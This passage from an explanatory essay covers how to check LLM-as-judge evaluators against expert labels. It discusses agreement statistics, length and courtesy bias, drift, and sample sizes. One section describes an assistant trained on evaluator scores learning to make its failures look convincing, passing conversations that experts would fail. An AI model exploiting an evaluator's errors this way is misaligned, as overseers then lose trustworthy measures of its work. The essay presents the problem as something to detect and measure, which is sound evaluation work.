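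### Agreement between experts

Whether 85% is good depends on how often two experts agree when they read the same transcript. In the table, the evaluator and the experts would agree on 60% of transcripts by chance, so Cohen's kappa is $(0.85-0.60)/(1-0.60)$, or about 0.63.

In *DART*, the judge's kappa with people was 0.66, compared with 0.72 between the two human annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a similar gap, 0.71 against 0.76. Correlation is a weaker test, because a judge that is always too strict can still correlate well with people. Of 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For graded scores, a weighted kappa distinguishes near misses from large errors. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using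 a five-level scale matched the experts' score exactly in only 66.7% of cases but came within one level in 98.5%.

The comparison can easily favour the evaluator by accident. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people. On whether an answer met checkable requirements, the raters' correlation with each other was 0.474. Five judges had an average correlation of 0.418 with individual raters and 0.519 with the raters' average. Averaging removes some of the raters' individual noise, so the judges appear to outperform the raters when compared with the average, but they do worse when both are compared with individual raters. The company can avoid this by holding out one expert and comparing both that expert and the evaluator with the remaining experts.

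An evaluator can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If two experts each correctly judge whether a transcript has the intended quality 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 68% of transcripts. A perfect evaluator would agree with each of them on 80%.

### Results by subgroup

An evaluator can match the experts' overall level of agreement and still make most of its errors on one kind of case. Shen and colleagues warn that uneven judge performance can make an evaluation biased or unstable. Suppose 60 of the 200 fresh transcripts concern billing, and the evaluator agrees with the experts on 42 of them (70%) and on 128 of the other 140 (91%). The 21-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

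Estimates of agreement are less precise for smaller groups. With ten transcripts about closing an account, the standard error would be about 11 points at 85% agreement. The company should also choose its subgroups before seeing the results, because if it tests 20 groups at the 5% level, about one will look unusual by chance.

The most informative group may be one of the smallest. A random sample of 200 would contain only about six polite failures, far too few for a useful estimate. The company can partly make up for this by editing transcripts.

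### Pairs that differ only in a competing feature

To test whether courtesy affects the evaluator's verdicts, the company makes two versions of the same conversation, one with a polite sign-off from the customer and one without. The repair is identical in both, so the verdict should be too. If the evaluator passes only the polite version in 18 of 100 such pairs, and never passes only the other one, courtesy is affecting its verdicts. The company can also make a neutral edit, such as changing the customer's name, to see how often a verdict changes simply because the text did.

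The company can test whether length affects the evaluator's scores by adding exchanges that don't affect the repair. Experts don't need to judge the quality of each conversation, but one should check a sample of the edits, because deleting a message like "Thanks, the connection is back" would remove evidence that the repair worked.

### When length passes for human preference

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether a judge's activations still hold useful information when its verdict is wrong. One of their tests used the hard part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. They ran 50 judges and used human labels to train a probe on each judge's activations.

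| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' own verdicts, averaged over both answer orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

A rule that only compares lengths achieves most of the increase from 45.6% to 84.6%, so the increase may mostly reflect length rather than a human preference missing from the judges' verdicts. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, a classifier that used only length reached 96%, while the probe reached 90.7%.

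About half of the probe's advantage over chance remained after the researchers controlled for length, position, formatting and other surface features. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the judges' verdicts scored 48.2%. The activations therefore contained information beyond length, but much less than the headline figure suggests. The researchers could control only for the features they measured.

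Across eight benchmarks, the probe tended to improve more on the judge's verdicts where length better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram take this as a sign of where it is worth reading a judge's activations. Without the controls, the same pattern could arise because the probe had only learned length.

The support company could run an equivalent check by training a very small classifier on length, topic and courtesy alone and reporting its agreement beside the evaluator's. In the earlier courtesy example, that classifier would already score 94%.

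An evaluator can pass every paired test and still be unable to recognise a correct repair, because removing a bias doesn't by itself make an evaluator accurate. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the activation direction that encoded length, the judges lost their length bias, but their agreement with human labels did not change.

### What the logs changed

To find out what the logs contributed, the company trains a second evaluator from the same pretrained model with the original 200 expert labels and no logs. Both evaluators then judge the same 200 fresh transcripts. Suppose the evaluator trained with logs is right and the labels-only evaluator wrong on 24 transcripts, and the reverse is true on 10. The labels-only evaluator then agrees with the experts on 78% of the transcripts, compared with 85% for the evaluator trained with logs.

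Only those 34 transcripts distinguish the two evaluators. If the evaluators were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the logs probably improved overall agreement. Treating the two percentages as if they came from separate samples would make the comparison less sensitive, because the standard error of the difference would be 3.9 points instead of 2.9.

An evaluator's overall score can rise even though it has started to measure something else, as when PairRM's average rose while its Chat Hard score fell below chance. The company should therefore run the subgroup and paired tests on both evaluators. If adding a polite sign-off changes 4% of the labels-only evaluator's verdicts and 18% of the verdicts of the one that also learned from the logs, the logs have made the evaluator rely more on courtesy.

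Mukherjee and Sitaram's data include such a before-and-after comparison, although for fine-tuning on human labels instead of logs. They fine-tuned a judge with 24 billion parameters on 3,349 labels. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on the safety benchmark but rose from 69.0% to 71.5% outside it. They had not tuned the training settings, and better settings might have prevented the fall.

### Why agreement among judges is not enough

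Running several judges on every transcript costs far less than hiring experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) examined how much a team can learn this way. They had five judges score 1,200 answers from an AI coach for dental hygiene students on seven criteria. They checked for missing or invalid scores, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, and looked for judges that favoured models from their own family. They also tested whether the choice between two coaching models depended on the judge.

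The screening exposed 35 cut-off answers from one coaching model and gave the researchers grounds to drop one local judge, but it could not establish which judges were right. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 121 of 400 answers, including 39 that no other judge flagged. It may have caught errors that the other four judges missed, or it may have flagged answers too readily. The agreement figures would be the same in both cases, so only an expert could tell which was true. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a comparison with experts, which they have not yet carried out.

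Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues compared AI judges' scores with human scores. On whether the language was acceptable, the judges' correlation with each other was 0.356, almost the same as the 0.357 between people, but their correlation with people was only 0.207, or 58% of the human level. On the checkable requirements, their correlation with people reached 88% of the human level. Averaging more judges did not bring the scores closer to people's, because the judges shared a pattern that the people did not.

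*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did on analyses of human rights cases, but both groups ranked the three systems in the same order. Judges can therefore be good enough to rank systems that differ clearly and still be unreliable on individual cases. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models almost identically, and the paper takes this as a sign that they respond to real differences in quality. That may be true, but a shared preference for longer answers could produce the same agreement.

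Stable scores have the same limitation. An evaluator that only counted words would give a transcript the same score every time. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of six test conditions. Those scores are stable but can't separate good answers from bad ones. Unstable scores are still a reason to distrust an evaluator. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports about 200% more inconsistency when the competing answers were close in quality.

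### Has the evaluator changed, or the logs?

All these tests describe the evaluator at the time of sampling. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, point out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because the cases change. A judge that runs on a vendor's model can also change without notice.

A fixed set of old cases with human labels helps to show whether scores shifted because the judge changed or because the cases did. In tests for *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers mixed 200 such "anchors" into a stream of new cases and then replaced the judge with a later Gemini model. The new judge was more lenient by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. The anchors had stayed the same, so any shift in their scores had to come from the judge.

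The support company could rerun the evaluator on its 200 test transcripts every month without buying new labels. If those scores stay the same while the pass rate on new logs changes, the logs have changed. The company then needs expert labels on some of the new logs to tell whether the assistant has improved or the evaluator now makes more mistakes. Experts should also re-judge a few of the test transcripts in case their own criteria have changed.

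### New customers and new tasks

When the company gains customers or products, the distribution of conversations, $p(x)$, shifts. A change in the mix of topics is easy to see in the logs. If billing grows from 30% to 50% of conversations, overall agreement falls from 85% to about 81%, even if agreement on each topic stays the same. The company can calculate the drop by reweighting its existing results.

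A new product line has no results to reweight, so the company should buy labels there. Even mildly unfamiliar cases can lower an evaluator's accuracy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Their largest judge scored 76.9% on new solutions to problems from its training set and 71.4% on problems it had not seen, although both sets of problems came from the same collection. Test transcripts that closely resemble training cases can therefore make an evaluator look better than it is.

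### Newer models writing the logs

Updating the assistant changes the distribution of answers to a given request, even when customers ask the same things, and this can change the evaluator's error rates. The pass rate may jump on the day of the update, but it can also stay level if better answers and new errors cancel out.

Singh and colleagues simulated such updates by training judges on solutions from older models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, and testing them on solutions from newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct solution in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. The results below are for unseen questions and the training method that combined imitation with preference learning.

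| Judge and subject | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers | Newer answers, after retraining on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B, maths | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B, maths | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |
| Ministral-8B, mixed subjects | 45.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-24B, mixed subjects | 53.9% | 52.9% | 57.3% |

Accuracy fell in every case, though only by about a point on mixed subjects. Out-of-date training doesn't explain the whole drop. The same models without any judge training also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the newer maths solutions, so those solutions were evidently harder to judge. The gains from retraining are better evidence that the old training data had become a handicap. One further round of training on newer answers helped less than retraining from scratch. For a Mistral judge trained by preference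 learning alone, the extra round raised accuracy on new maths questions from 65.4% to 66.1%, while training from scratch on newer answers reached 69.7%.

These tasks had checkable solutions, so the sizes may not carry over to support conversations. But after each major update, the company should still label a random sample of the new version's conversations before trusting the old agreement figure.

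### Training the assistant against the evaluator

If the company rewards its assistant for high scores, the share of passed conversations that experts would also pass changes most. This training can make the assistant's failures more convincing, as the earlier update did. If the evaluator starts passing 60% of unsolved conversations instead of a third, while the assistant still solves 70% of problems, the pass rate rises from 75% to 83%. But experts would pass only 78% of the passed conversations, down from 87%, and the evaluator's overall agreement with them falls from 85% to 77%.

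*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak judges may accept very long but incorrect answers, which then mislead training. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small language model on preferences from a judge that LLMBar had misled, and it favoured the better answer in 46.3% of held-out pairs. When they trained it on human labels, it did so in 82.5%. The test had only 80 pairs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

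If the evaluator's scores rise without a matching rise in expert approval, training may be exploiting the evaluator's errors. The company should label a random sample of conversations from the newly trained assistant, plus some of its highest-scoring ones, where those errors are most likely to appear. Any overall estimate should give the extra labels their usual weights.

### Reviews limited to flagged cases

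Companies often send experts only the conversations that an evaluator flags as failures, so the experts see its false alarms but not its misses. In the running example, the evaluator would flag 50,000 of the 200,000 logs, and experts would confirm 80% of the flags. The evaluator would also pass 20,000 unsolved conversations, which the experts would never see. If that number doubled, they would still confirm 80% of the flags.

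Checking only the answers a judge flags can make the judge look more reliable than it is. In the dental study, Granite-4.2-30B flagged invented claims in only 16 of 400 answers, and at least one other judge agreed with 81% of those flags. But it did not flag 79 answers that two or more other judges flagged. Without expert labels, nobody knows how many of the 79 contained real errors, but a review of Granite's flags alone would have left out all of them.

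The company therefore has to label a random sample of the transcripts that the evaluator passed. In a sample of 100, it should expect about 13 unsolved conversations. Finding 27 would suggest that the misses had roughly doubled. Even if it found none, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, or 4,500 of the 150,000 conversations that passed.

### How many labels a test needs

If the evaluator agrees with the experts on 85% of 200 random transcripts, the standard error is

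$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. Detecting a change takes many more labels, because both the old and the new figure are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1 = 0.85$ to $p_2 = 0.80$ at the 5% level, each sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 900.$$

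At the illustrative price of 5 dollars a label, the two samples would cost 9,000 dollars. Smaller samples can detect only larger falls.

| Labels in each sample | Standard error of one estimate | Fall from 85% with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 points | about 24 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | about 16 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points | about 11 points |
| 400 | 1.8 points | about 8 points |
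| 900 | 1.2 points | about 5 points |

With 200 labels each time, the company has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a five-point fall in agreement. If agreement goes from 85% to 82%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 4. The company can report that it found no clear change, but it can't claim that the evaluator is stable.

Still, 200 labels are enough to draw several conclusions. The evaluator clearly beats always answering "solved", because it is right on 40 transcripts where that answer is wrong and wrong on only 10 where that answer is right. The labels are also enough to detect a 21-point weakness on billing. Comparing two evaluators on the same transcripts, as with the labels-only version, can detect smaller differences than comparing results across time. Edited pairs need hardly any expert labels, and a modest random sample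 is enough to correct the average success rate.

Adding 50 labels a month would give the company 600 after a year, enough to detect slow changes, but late. Checking for a fall every month at the 5% level also creates false alarms. Twelve independent checks of an unchanged evaluator have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* uses tests designed for continual checking and limits false alarms to 10% for each of its two causes.

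Deciding when to update the evaluator also takes labels, which are scarce. Kleinkop and colleagues repeatedly revised judges' prompts on streams of 500 turns from e-commerce chatbot conversations. These updates could restore performance after the researchers shifted the distribution of scores, but no method or schedule worked best everywhere. One rule, which had an immediate human score for every turn, triggered an update when the average error on recent cases passed a threshold. A company that buys 50 labels a month would have to compare that threshold with an agreement figure that has a standard error of about 5 points. It may do better to time its larger samples to known events, such as a new version of the assistant, and use the monthly labels to look for serious failures in between.
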